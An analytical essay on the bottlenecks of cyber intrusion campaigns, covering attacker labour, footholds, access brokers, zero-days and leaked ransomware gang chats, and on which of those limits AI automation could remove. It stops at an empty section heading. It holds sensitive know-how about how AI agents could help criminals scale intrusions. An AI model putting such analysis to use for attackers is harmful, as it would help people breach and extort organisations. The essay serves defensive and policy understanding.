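# What limits intrusion campaigns, and which of those limits automation removes

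## What is an intrusion campaign, and what would count as its bottleneck?

An intrusion campaign is a sustained effort by one actor to break into one or more organisations' computer networks and then steal, extort or spy. The actor may be a criminal gang, a hacker for hire or an intelligence service. Such campaigns are common. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), part of the American telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries.

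Several things could be keeping that number from being twice as high. Attackers may lack skilled people or ways into networks. Defenders may catch most of them, or build networks in which a break-in doesn't give access to anything valuable. Attackers may also struggle to turn what they steal into money. Which of these limits matters most is now a practical question, because AI can do part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites extensive research showing that AI systems can support attackers at several steps of an attack. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects near-term advances to favour attackers, partly by "compressing key stages of the attack lifecycle". But shortening a stage leads to more break-ins only if that stage was limiting how many attackers could carry out.

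### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion has five stages. First, attackers choose a target. Second, they gain an unauthorised foothold, known as initial access, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Third, they spread to other machines and accounts in the same organisation (lateral movement), because the first machine they reach is rarely the one they need. Fourth, they achieve their goal, which might be to copy files, lock them or break something. Finally, they profit, as when a gang collects a ransom and launders it, or a spy agency's analysts read what its hackers stole.

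Specialists mostly use two models that are more detailed. The older one is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin adapted from American military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). It has seven links: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They called it a chain because breaking any one link stops the whole intrusion.

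In their own case study, Lockheed Martin's response team observed three related break-in attempts in March 2009. For the third, the intruders had a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix. That was a big improvement in one link, but at other links they reused a backdoor and an internet address from their earlier attempts. The defenders recognised both by then and blocked the attempt.

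The newer map is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour run by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE sorts that behaviour into tactics, the goals an intruder pursues, such as "Initial Access", "Lateral Movement" and "Exfiltration" (stealing data). As of October 2026, there are 15 tactics for company networks, with 227 techniques under them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older texts list 14 tactics because MITRE split one in two in April 2026.

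ATT&CK looks like a sequence when read from left to right, but attackers can take the tactics in a different order, repeat some and skip others (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers also sometimes delay a stage to avoid showing defenders a capability they want to keep. A campaign can therefore be slow even when it has enough staff.

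Both maps end with what intruders do to the victim's systems and leave out how anyone makes money from it. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses*, part of a draft report on AI and cyberattacks, adds this last stage, which includes selling stolen card data and laundering the proceeds. A defender who wants to protect a network can reasonably leave it out, but the omission is a problem for anyone listing what limits a campaign, because a shortage of buyers or launderers would not appear on either map.

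### Three kinds of campaign

MITRE uses "campaign" for any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period "with common targets and objectives". It helps to separate three kinds of campaign, because attackers with different goals face different obstacles.

In opportunistic crime, attackers start from a weakness and hit whoever has it. For example, MITRE lists a campaign in which a group called the CyberAv3ngers defaced the screens of one make of industrial controller around the world, in several unrelated sectors, although the group wanted attention rather than money.

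Ransomware and extortion campaigns against chosen firms involve more target selection and more work inside the network. The attackers lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. One ransomware intrusion on MITRE's list still took only five days, and researchers thought the attackers had probably followed a widely circulated playbook.

State espionage campaigns can last for years. Operation CuckooBees, which targeted technology and manufacturing companies in East Asia, Western Europe and North America, began by 2019 and was still under way in May 2022. Its aim was probably to steal research documents, blueprints and source code. Such campaigns can also be selective. In the SolarWinds operation, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hackers inserted malicious code into a routine software update. About 18,000 customers were affected,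 but the hackers followed up on far fewer. Since they had more footholds than they used, something other than initial access limited how many organisations they pursued. It could have been staff, interest or fear of exposure, but we can't tell which from these numbers alone.

The line between the first two kinds is blurry. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon considers many ransomware campaigns opportunistic, and that small and midsize businesses make up about 96% of ransomware victims of known size. The line between crime and espionage looks sharper. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the firm's investigations during 2025, reports that criminal groups sought immediate impact while sophisticated espionage groups sought extreme persistence. A tool that saves two days may therefore help a criminal group but be of little use to spies who plan to stay in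 a network for two years.

### What makes a step a bottleneck

A bottleneck, or rate-limiting step, is the step whose capacity sets how many campaigns succeed, so easing any other step changes little. *AI and Cybersecurity*, from the Golden Gate Institute, a research organisation that worked with a panel of security experts, gives the clearest account of how this applies to cyberattacks. The institute calls it an "early, partial draft". It supports its argument with examples, and the institute has not fitted the argument to attack data. Its forecasts about particular AI models are dated because they start from GPT-4, but its underlying reasoning does not depend on those forecasts.

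The institute starts by asking why, if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some type each week, they don't carry out 2,000. They would presumably do more if nothing stood in the way, so at least one of two things must be limiting the number.

Some steps in an intrusion campaign have diminishing returns, meaning they get harder the more an attacker does them. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of a scammer who sends tailored emails to a company's employees. AI lets the scammer write more emails, but finding employees with enough about themselves online to make an email convincing gets progressively harder. When a step's returns fall steeply, it limits the pace of the campaign. A member of the expert panel described the same pattern in waves of ransomware, where every gang uses an easy new way in at once and the spike ends within a couple of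 weeks because they have "used up" the vulnerable victims.

The other is a thermostatic effect, in which the response to attacks grows as attacks increase and pushes their number back down. Police make arrests, victims tighten security, software makers fix flaws, and governments may retaliate. An attacker who triples the volume of attacks gives defenders three times as many chances to notice the method and block it.

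If AI automates one step, the campaign is then limited by the steps it has not automated, such as hiring people who can exploit stolen passwords. Automating a step that was already easy changes little. One panellist thought this applies to state attacks on infrastructure, which already succeed cheaply without AI. In that panellist's view, states are generally limited by the intelligence they need to carry out an operation rather than by technical skill.

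The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly raise the rate of attacks if three conditions hold:

- The advance helps with all of the rate-limiting steps.
- No important thermostatic effect is in play.
- The same advance does not help defenders to the same degree.

These conditions are demanding, but AI can still have an effect when one of them fails. A weak police response, for example, would shrink an increase in attacks without cancelling it. The institute accepts that an advance will generally have some impact, which could be small or large.

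In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use "bottleneck" differently, to mean a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and scalability. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is a drastic drop in the resources needed for stages that used to take a lot of them. For example, finding a zero-day can take an expert months.

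An expensive stage is not necessarily a bottleneck. If gangs can already get into plenty of networks through old, unpatched flaws, cheap zero-days may bring them few extra victims. But high costs also keep some people out of the business, so when costs fall, newcomers can start attacking even if no existing gang gets any busier. Any useful account of bottlenecks has to count those newcomers too.

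Murray and colleagues, a group led from the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine attack scenarios without assuming a single limit. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They found that AI raised risk through all four factors, and that no one factor was key across the scenarios. In such a model, doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected harm, unless the experts who supply the estimates lower another factor to allow for, say, a shortage of victims. The group warns against using its exact numbers for decisions. Evidence from real attacks is needed to show whether harm grows this way or reaches a ceiling.

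### A formula for the limits

A simple formula shows what a ceiling would mean. It is an illustration only, and nobody has estimated its terms together:

completed campaigns = the smaller of M and s × min(L, A)

Here min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. All quantities cover the same period, such as a year, and for simplicity each break-in at one organisation counts as one campaign.

- L is labour: how many intrusions the attackers can staff. It covers everyone with the time and skill to take an intrusion from the first foothold to the goal, newcomers included.
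- A is access: the supply of usable footholds. Attackers may find these themselves or get them from an access broker, a criminal who obtains footholds and passes them on for a price or a share.
- s is the share of intrusions, between 0 and 1, that get past both detection and the design of the victim's network.
- M is how many successes the attackers can turn into money or intelligence. It depends on things like how many victims will pay, how much money launderers can move and how many stolen documents analysts can read.

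An intrusion needs a foothold and someone to work on it, so the scarcer of the two limits the number of attempts. Suppose attackers have more footholds than people. Using an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps with little human direction) to find more footholds would then add no attempts. An agent that does the work of a skilled intruder would add attempts until footholds ran short. If M is already the smallest term, neither agent makes a difference, because the extra break-ins yield nothing the attackers can use.

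Unlike the other terms, the share s scales the attempts instead of capping them. Raising s increases completed campaigns whether people or footholds are scarce, as long as M is not the limit. This fits the Golden Gate Institute's view that AI that improves the quality of attacks should matter more than AI that only increases their quantity. Better attacks do not require the extra volume that alerts defenders.

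The formula leaves a lot out. It treats the four terms as independent, but a thermostatic effect would link them, because more attempts lead to more patches and more alert defenders, which lowers A and s. Real limits also take effect gradually, as in the scammer's search for targets. The total also obscures differences between attackers. One gang may be short of footholds while another has more than it can use, although access brokers partly even this out.

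### How to tell which limit binds

The formula suggests testing each candidate by checking whether the number of successful attacks changed when that limit eased or tightened. A sudden glut of footholds, for example, should sharply increase the number of completed campaigns if A sets the total, but barely change it if M does.

Police action against "booters" shows how the test works. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic. These attacks don't involve breaking into a network, so they are only an analogy for intrusions, but researchers can measure them unusually well. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the volume of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for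 around six weeks at most. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little visible effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) had also found only a temporary drop after the FBI took down 15 booter sites in December 2018.

So the supply of working websites did limit attacks, but only until they were replaced. The answer depends on how long one waits before counting attacks, and on having something to compare the count with. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that used search adverts to warn would-be customers that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the apparent effect faded soon after the adverts stopped. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after count, because a worldwide lull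 could not explain the difference.

The test is harder to run on intrusions. Several limits often change at once, and a flat count can mean either that the limit did not matter or that attackers quickly found a way around it. The count also includes only break-ins that someone noticed. This is a particular problem with espionage, where dwell time, the period from the start of an intrusion to its detection, can last years.

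## How far does the attackers' own labour limit them?

In the formula above, L is the number of intrusions that attackers can staff. The argument that L is the smallest term starts from the premise that organisations with weak defences far outnumber the people who could break into them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They think a shortage of attackers is a large part of why the other businesses have got away without one. Before AI, an intrusion needed a person at many steps, from picking the target to finding a way through an unfamiliar network. Few people have the training, many of those who do can earn a comfortable living in legal software jobs, and the risk of arrest deters some of the rest.

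A surplus of weak firms doesn't show that attackers lack people, because a firm can be easy to break into and still not be worth the trouble. More direct evidence comes from the leaked internal chats of two ransomware gangs.

### Inside Conti and Black Basta

Conti was one of the largest ransomware gangs of the early 2020s. In February 2022 it declared its support for the Russian government, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by publishing its chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) covers 168,624 of these messages, from 463 aliases. The number of aliases is a poor guide to the number of staff, because it probably includes outside partners and some people used several aliases. A better guide is a message in which a manager called Mango gave his boss, Stern, the monthly pay budget for his teams. The averages here are calculated from his figures.

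| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one member had not yet started) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

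Mango seems to have run only one branch of the Conti gang. The number of employees also changed a lot. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site whose author read the logs day by day, reports that Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Several times, Conti fired many people at once because it feared a security breach.

Much of the gang's work was dull. Testers checked its malware against Windows' built-in antivirus roughly every four hours, because Microsoft updated the antivirus about that often. Their manager told a new recruit that the job was "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Staff complained that they worked for days without sleep or breaks and that managers ignored their requests for time off. Low-level employees often burned out or left. Gray and colleagues found that ransomware operations centre on the mundane upkeep of infrastructure, whereas earlier research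 on cybercrime stressed the allure of experimenting.

Conti could probably have paid for many more such workers. Mango's teams cost about $1.8 million a year. Gray and colleagues cite an estimate from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that the gang took in $180 million in ransoms in 2021. Much of that went to affiliates, the partners who carry out intrusions for a share of the ransom. In the split payments that Gray and colleagues traced, Conti most often kept 20%. At that rate, Conti would have kept $36 million, about twenty times the cost of Mango's teams.

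The Conti ransomware group struggled to find suitable people. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes recruiters who bought unauthorised access to a Russian job site's CVs, then complained that they were getting too many irrelevant candidates. Stern, the group's leader, offered a bonus to anyone who brought in a coder who stayed for more than a month. The people who turned a foothold into control of a whole network had the least time off, and a free weekend was cause for celebration, because one absence could give defenders the chance to stop an intrusion.

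Former Conti members founded the second gang, Black Basta, in April 2022. Its chats leaked in February 2025 and cover the year from September 2023. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) counted 49 accounts, 21 of them active for at least 250 days. The gang named about 580 victims on its website between April 2022 and January 2025, or roughly 18 a month, and the true number is probably higher. So a few dozen people, with some outside partners, were enough to make it a major gang.

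The group's members mostly kept office hours. Their messages clustered between 8:00 and 19:00 from Monday to Friday and nearly stopped over the New Year holidays. An exchange from 20 December 2023 shows that a member called Lapa sent about 400,000 spam messages in half an hour, then another 300,000 to American addresses, and stopped because "not much came back". The leader, known as gg, suggested sending more before everyone left for the holidays. Sending emails took almost no labour, but sending more of them brought in few victims.

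### Cheap workers, rare skills and a busy boss

"Labour" in these logs covers at least three things: the number of workers, rare expertise and managers' attention. Automation would affect each differently.

Routine workers were cheap. Black Basta employed callers to pressure victims by phone and paid them about $5 each time a victim picked up and talked, according to Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025), a security firm's study of the gang's leaked chats. On a good day a caller earned $20 to $50. Replacing routine workers with AI would save a gang little money, but it would save a lot of recruiting and leave fewer people who could quit, talk to the police or leak the chats.

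Expertise was scarcer. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025) identifies coders as one of the hardest roles for the gang to fill. Two people did most of the work of disguising malware from security software. An AI agent that could do such specialist work would probably add more to L than one that replaced many callers.

Pay doesn't reliably show which skills were rare. A senior member called yy, who wrote code and ran the servers, received 10–15% of some ransoms, including about $133,000 from one payment of $1.3 million. But yy was a close associate of gg, so his share may reflect trust as much as skill. At Conti, the reverse engineers were paid less on average than the main team, though their work sounds more specialised than most.

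Gangs could also buy expertise instead of hiring specialists. According to Flare, Black Basta's members paid other criminals for exploits (working attacks on software flaws), help disguising malware, spam campaigns and access to networks. A gang that lacks a specialist may still be able to get the skill it needs if someone is selling it.

Management attention may have been the scarcest of the three. At Black Basta, gg wrote 83,450 of roughly 200,000 messages, and Yoshikawa and colleagues found him in virtually every conversation. He directed attacks, had the final say on ransom demands, and reprimanded yy for leaving socks and towels around the office. Some office staff asked gg's permission to step away from their computers for a few minutes. Lapa, the second most active member, was "constantly busy", according to the leaker of the chats, quoted by TechSpot. The security company Halcyon's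 blog post *BlackBasta Ransomware Group's Internal Chat Logs Leaked* mentions an administrator who complained of overwhelming demands and lower pay than others.

Conti had similar trouble. Several times a week, someone reminded the managers about overdue bills for servers and internet domains. The sums were small, and in one case the fund for such expenses was short by $1,240. In September 2020 an employee admitted that the gang had forgotten to pay for a domain and had probably lost the infected machines that relied on it. Because of simple oversights like this, Conti repeatedly lost footholds that could have earned ransoms, according to Krebs on Security. Mango also complained that victims who wanted to negotiate sometimes waited half a day for a reply.

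AI could easily take over some of this bookkeeping, but it may help less with the decisions that gg kept for himself. If he insisted on approving every ransom demand, AI agents that carried out more intrusions would also give him more demands to approve.

gg's arrest in June 2024 gives only limited evidence of how much the gang depended on him. Armenian authorities arrested him on 21 June and released him two days later, and he wrote nothing in the chats until 2 July. The gang's message traffic fell from July, but the drop may have other causes. Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest summer holidays, a move to another platform and fear of the police after an attack on a large American hospital network in May. Flare points out that several core members stop appearing in June without any sign of a quarrel, so the leaked file may be incomplete.

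### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

The surplus of weak targets has an explanation that doesn't depend on a shortage of people to attack them. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley start from the fact that most internet users come to no apparent harm each year, even though many take poor precautions. They argue that a mass attacker has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

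Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sets out the economics. An attack is worth making only if

E(G) > C

where E(G) is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley argues that this cost, which others often treat as negligible, is the main brake on attackers.

Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds little to the total cost, as with spam. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims because each one takes separate effort. A hand-run intrusion into a company's network is non-scalable, so the attacker has to choose victims carefully.

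Choosing targets well is difficult when few are worth attacking. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Signs that reliable are rare. Herley compares them to mammograms, which after decades of work flag women who have cancer at only about 14.5 times the rate of women who don't. An attacker with a weaker sign has to stick to the few most obvious targets and leave most of the good ones alone.

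Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that this kind of attacker needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few victims. Companies fit that description much better than ordinary internet users do. ZoomInfo, a business database, was the website mentioned most often in Black Basta's chats, and the gang typically set its opening demand at 1–3% of a victim's annual revenue, according to Analyst1. Krebs on Security reports that Conti focused on companies with annual revenue above $100 million. Both gangs seem to have used their skilled labour where they expected it to earn the most.

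Herley's argument implies that labour limits attackers through its cost as well as its supply, so the number of intrusions can be low even when nobody is short of staff. If AI makes an intrusion cheaper, some victims who weren't worth the effort will become worth it. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind see this drop in cost as the main danger. It is also why Murphy and Stone expect more attacks on what they call trailing-edge organisations, firms that invest little in security and have so far relied on attackers not bothering with them.

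I would put more weight on the reasoning here than on the examples, which are mostly about consumers.

 Herley treats bank passwords as the best prize available from them and mentions ransomware only as another possible strategy.

### Attackers who put off work

Attackers also economise on their tools. Earlier research had found that attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this with a model of when a mass attacker bothers to develop something new. Building an exploit for a new flaw has a large upfront cost, while continuing to use an old one is cheap. The old exploit loses value only as owners update their machines:

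machines still vulnerable after time t = N × θ × e^(−λt)

Here N is the number of machines, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. One study they cite found that fixing 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, the formula implies that half of them are still vulnerable after about 55 days. An attacker earning enough from those machines has little reason to pay for a new exploit yet.

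The model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, because a second would mostly give them access to machines they can already break into. It also predicts that they will prefer easily exploited flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on two million attack signatures recorded by the antivirus company Symantec, and the data supported them.

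The evidence is limited because the printed sample records involve flaws from 2003 to 2009, and because antivirus software may miss the newest attacks, which would make attackers look lazier than they are. The model also leaves out specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets. Members of Black Basta discussed some flaws, and how to exploit them, within days of disclosure, so the group was quicker than the model's mass attacker.

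A shortage of exploit writers probably wasn't the main limit on mass attackers, because many attackers use the same exploits and a few writers can supply them all. But how slowly attackers switch to new flaws depends on the upfront cost. Under the model, they will switch sooner if AI lowers that cost, so defenders shouldn't count on the old delay.

### Do states run short of skilled people?

Labour is least likely to limit well-resourced states. The member of the Golden Gate Institute for AI's expert panel cited earlier thought that such states mainly lack intelligence about their targets. Other remarks from the panel suggest that states also choose to hold back. An operation often has a limited window of opportunity, and failure can expose sensitive sources. Governments also know that their own networks are vulnerable, which one panellist called the "glass house" effect. More hackers, human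 or AI, would not remove these reasons for restraint.

These are the opinions of unnamed experts, and no leak like Conti's has provided staff numbers to support them. They also don't apply to every state. One panellist noted that many small countries can't match even today's criminal gangs, and that AI could change this. Those countries may well lack expertise.

Criminals also hold back, though less. Gg approved the hospital attack in 2024 despite the risks, but Black Basta's negotiator warned gg afterwards that if a patient died, the United States would treat the attack as terrorism and American victims would then stop paying.

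### Which campaigns run short of people

Labour most plausibly limits extortion campaigns against large firms. Each intrusion needs skilled people available at the right moment and a manager to keep track of them, and both gangs struggled with one or the other. In opportunistic crime with scalable tools, each extra victim takes little work, so a shortage of workers should matter much less. How much labour limits espionage probably depends on the state behind it.

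Even for extortion, the evidence that labour limits attackers is only moderate. The leaks show that some staff were overworked and good recruits were hard to find, but not that more staff would have meant more victims. A better test would compare Conti's victim numbers before and after its payroll grew by 40% in twelve days of July 2021, although many employees were coders and testers who did not break into networks.

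The two leaks are also nearly one case, because Gg, who ran Black Basta, had been a manager at Conti under the name Tramp and kept the same mix of wages and commissions. Both gangs targeted large companies, whereas most ransomware victims of known size are smaller businesses. Smaller crews may have quite different problems. Even Black Basta's affiliates, who worked in separate teams with their own tools, mostly appear in the logs only when they had something to discuss with the gang.

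## How far does getting in limit them?

Black Basta paid other criminals for access to networks, so it valued footholds even though it was also struggling to find coders. If the supply of usable footholds, A in the formula, limits campaigns, closing one way in should prevent some of them. The number prevented depends on how easily attackers can switch to another way in.

### How intrusions begin

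Mandiant found that 32% of its 2025 cases with a known entry method began with an exploit for a software flaw. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, came second. "Prior compromise", Mandiant's term for an intruder using a foothold that a different group set up, came third. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* also ranks exploits first, but its other figures are quite different.

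| Way in | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| Voice phishing (Verizon: pretexting) | 11% | – | 6% |
| Prior compromise | 10% | 30% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious or hacked website | 8% | 10% | – |
| Email phishing (Verizon: all phishing) | 6% | – | 16% |
| Password guessing | – | 20% | – |

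A dash means there is no separate figure. The sources disagree partly because they use different labels. Verizon's "pretexting" means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone, so it overlaps with voice phishing. The rows that involve phishing or pretexting add up to 17% for Mandiant and 22% for Verizon, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the separate figures. Verizon's main list also has no category for footholds inherited from another group, so Verizon presumably files many of those cases under however the first group got in.

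The two reports also cover different victims. Verizon pools cases from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, and counts only incidents in which data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Mandiant counts its own investigations of targeted attacks. Ransomware made up 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's cases. The dates matter less, because Verizon's period, November 2024 to October 2025, overlaps with Mandiant's, which is 2025, by ten months.

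Other samples rank entry methods differently. *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) reports that phishing came first in cases handled by Cisco's security team, Talos. *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware* (Palmer, 2026) reports that phishing, password guessing and other attacks on logins overtook software flaws in ransomware cases studied by the security firm Sophos. The mix also depends on the target within Mandiant's caseload. In intrusions into cloud services, voice phishing led with 23% and exploits accounted for only 6%.

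Intruders probably use stolen passwords more often than any of these samples suggest. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that an intruder who logs in with a valid password often leaves no evidence of how they got it.

The clearest sign of attackers switching routes is the decline of email phishing, which fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Mandiant links the fall to better automated filters and says attackers moved to voice phishing. The number of email phishing cases may not have fallen, since growth in other routes would also reduce its share. But if Mandiant is right, blocking one route mostly made attackers use a more laborious one, because a person has to steer each phone call, while one person can send thousands of emails. Tighter access may therefore increase the work per intrusion rather than reduce the number of intrusions, and AI that can hold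 a convincing phone conversation would remove some of that work.

### The market in footholds

A gang can also leave the break-in to someone else. Mandiant tracks dozens of groups that specialise in gaining footholds at many organisations, mostly with cheap and indiscriminate methods such as malicious adverts. In 9% of its 2025 investigations, one group broke in and another carried out the rest of the attack, up from 4% in 2022. This saves time for the skilled people whom Conti and Black Basta found hard to recruit.

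Traditionally, an access broker breaks in, then advertises the access for sale on a forum, giving the victim's country, industry and revenue. Sometimes a gang places the advert instead, describing the victims it wants and typically offering 20–50% of the profits. Other brokers and gangs have standing partnerships, whose terms outsiders rarely learn.

Brokers also sell passwords, many of them collected by malware called infostealers, which copies saved logins from people's computers. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), half of the ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked before the attack had them leak within 95 days of it. The timing suggests that the leaked passwords let the attackers in, but doesn't prove it.

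Brokers' commission of 20–50% is the best available clue to how scarce footholds are. By comparison, RansomHub, a service that supplied ransomware to other criminals until April 2025, took only 10% of each ransom. If good footholds were plentiful, competition between brokers ought to push their commission down. But the figures come from adverts, so final deals may differ. Brokers on commission also earn nothing when a victim refuses to pay, as most in Verizon's data did, so they may want a large share to compensate.

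By contrast, a broker in one of Mandiant's cases evidently had little trouble getting in. The broker, which spread fake copies of popular software, infected a company and passed the foothold to a ransomware gang. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, another fake download gave the same broker a second foothold, which it passed to a different gang.

Both observations make sense if footholds are plentiful but scarce in the companies buyers want. Buyers often want companies in a particular country or above a minimum revenue, and some refuse hospitals or government bodies because of the risk. A broker who infects computers at random will collect many footholds that these buyers don't want. A should include only the footholds that someone would use, which may be far fewer than the infected machines.

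### Why hand-offs now take seconds

In Mandiant's investigations, the median time between gaining a first foothold and handing it to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Mandiant dates the hand-off from the earliest activity it can attribute to the second group, including the arrival of that group's malware. Brokers now often install the second group's tools during the first infection, which makes the hand-off automatic, so a hand-off time of 22 seconds doesn't usually mean that a human buyer started work that quickly. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came 70 minutes after the first infection, and the second group started working in the network by hand 45 minutes later.

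The median can also exaggerate how much the whole market has changed. Suppose forum sales always take 8 hours and automated transfers always take 22 seconds. Once automated transfers make up more than half of all hand-offs, the median drops to 22 seconds, even though forum sales still take 8 hours.

The drop doesn't show that access is plentiful. Mandiant reads it as a sign of "closer collaboration", which is the better explanation. The drop shows that brokers increasingly have a buyer before they break in. That could be because gangs are short of footholds and want to reserve them, or equally because brokers have more than they can sell on forums and prefer a guaranteed customer.

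We could learn more from the delay after the hand-off. If gangs are short of footholds, they should start work on each new one quickly, whereas a shortage of people should cause footholds to pile up. Mandiant regularly saw the second group's tools in place well before anyone used them. That suggests some gangs had more access than they could work through at once, although they may have been waiting for a good moment or ignoring victims they didn't want.

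The share of ransomware cases that began with a prior compromise rose from 15% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which is also consistent with closer partnership between gangs and brokers. The rise shows that gangs relied more on brokers, but not that the total supply of footholds grew. The sample may be small, since the ransomware shares in the table could come from as few as 30 cases, nine of them prior compromises.

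### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant's mean time to exploit, another much-quoted number, is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack using the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was released.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers start using most of the flaws they exploit after the patch, because a few very early attacks can pull the mean down. If attackers start using nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days, yet an owner who patches quickly could have fixed nine of the ten in time. The mean also leaves out the great majority of known flaws, which attackers never use.

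The number also doesn't show when most victims are hit, because it is based only on the first attack on each flaw. At least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Google, Mandiant's parent company, tracked six more groups that used it after the patch.

More recent figures from the security firm Rapid7, for the third quarter of 2026, put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at only three days for high-severity flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This doesn't contradict Mandiant's negative number, because the two firms track different flaws and a flaw can become public before or after its patch.

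Faster exploitation adds to A at the start of a flaw's life, and slow patching adds to it at the end. Attackers without a zero-day can rely on what slow patching adds.

### How many zero-days there are, and who can afford them

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They included only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, so the true number is higher, especially for devices such as routers that can't run normal security software. A single attack on a phone can use three or more flaws, which raises the count without adding more ways in. Only 43 of the 90 were in products made for organisations.

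Charrier and colleagues attributed only nine of these zero-days to groups that were definitely or probably after money, and only two of those nine were reportedly used in attacks that ended in ransomware. Companies that sell spyware accounted for more zero-days than state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking this. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten.

Mandiant's investigations give no sign that zero-days limit criminal campaigns as a whole. Criminals' zero-days rose from five in 2024 to nine in 2025, while the share of investigations with a financial motive fell from 35% to 30%. If zero-days were the limit, campaigns should have increased with them. Two years of one firm's cases can't settle the matter, but ransomware gangs had other ways in, including old flaws, guessed passwords and brokers.

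It is harder to establish how much work a zero-day takes than how many are in use. Finding one can take months of expert work, but attackers have ways to spread or avoid that work. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits with each other. They also describe a campaign in which suspected Chinese spies targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws.

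Because that work must be done before the first attack, a zero-day suits a group that can rob many victims at once. The criminal group FIN11 has used zero-days this way in four of the last five years. A gang that works through a few companies by hand has less to gain from one.

Easier vulnerability research could let more groups copy FIN11. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned a large-scale attack with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. The 2025 figures mostly don't reflect this change. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data predate the "explosion" in attackers' use of AI for vulnerability research.

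### What happens when a new way in appears

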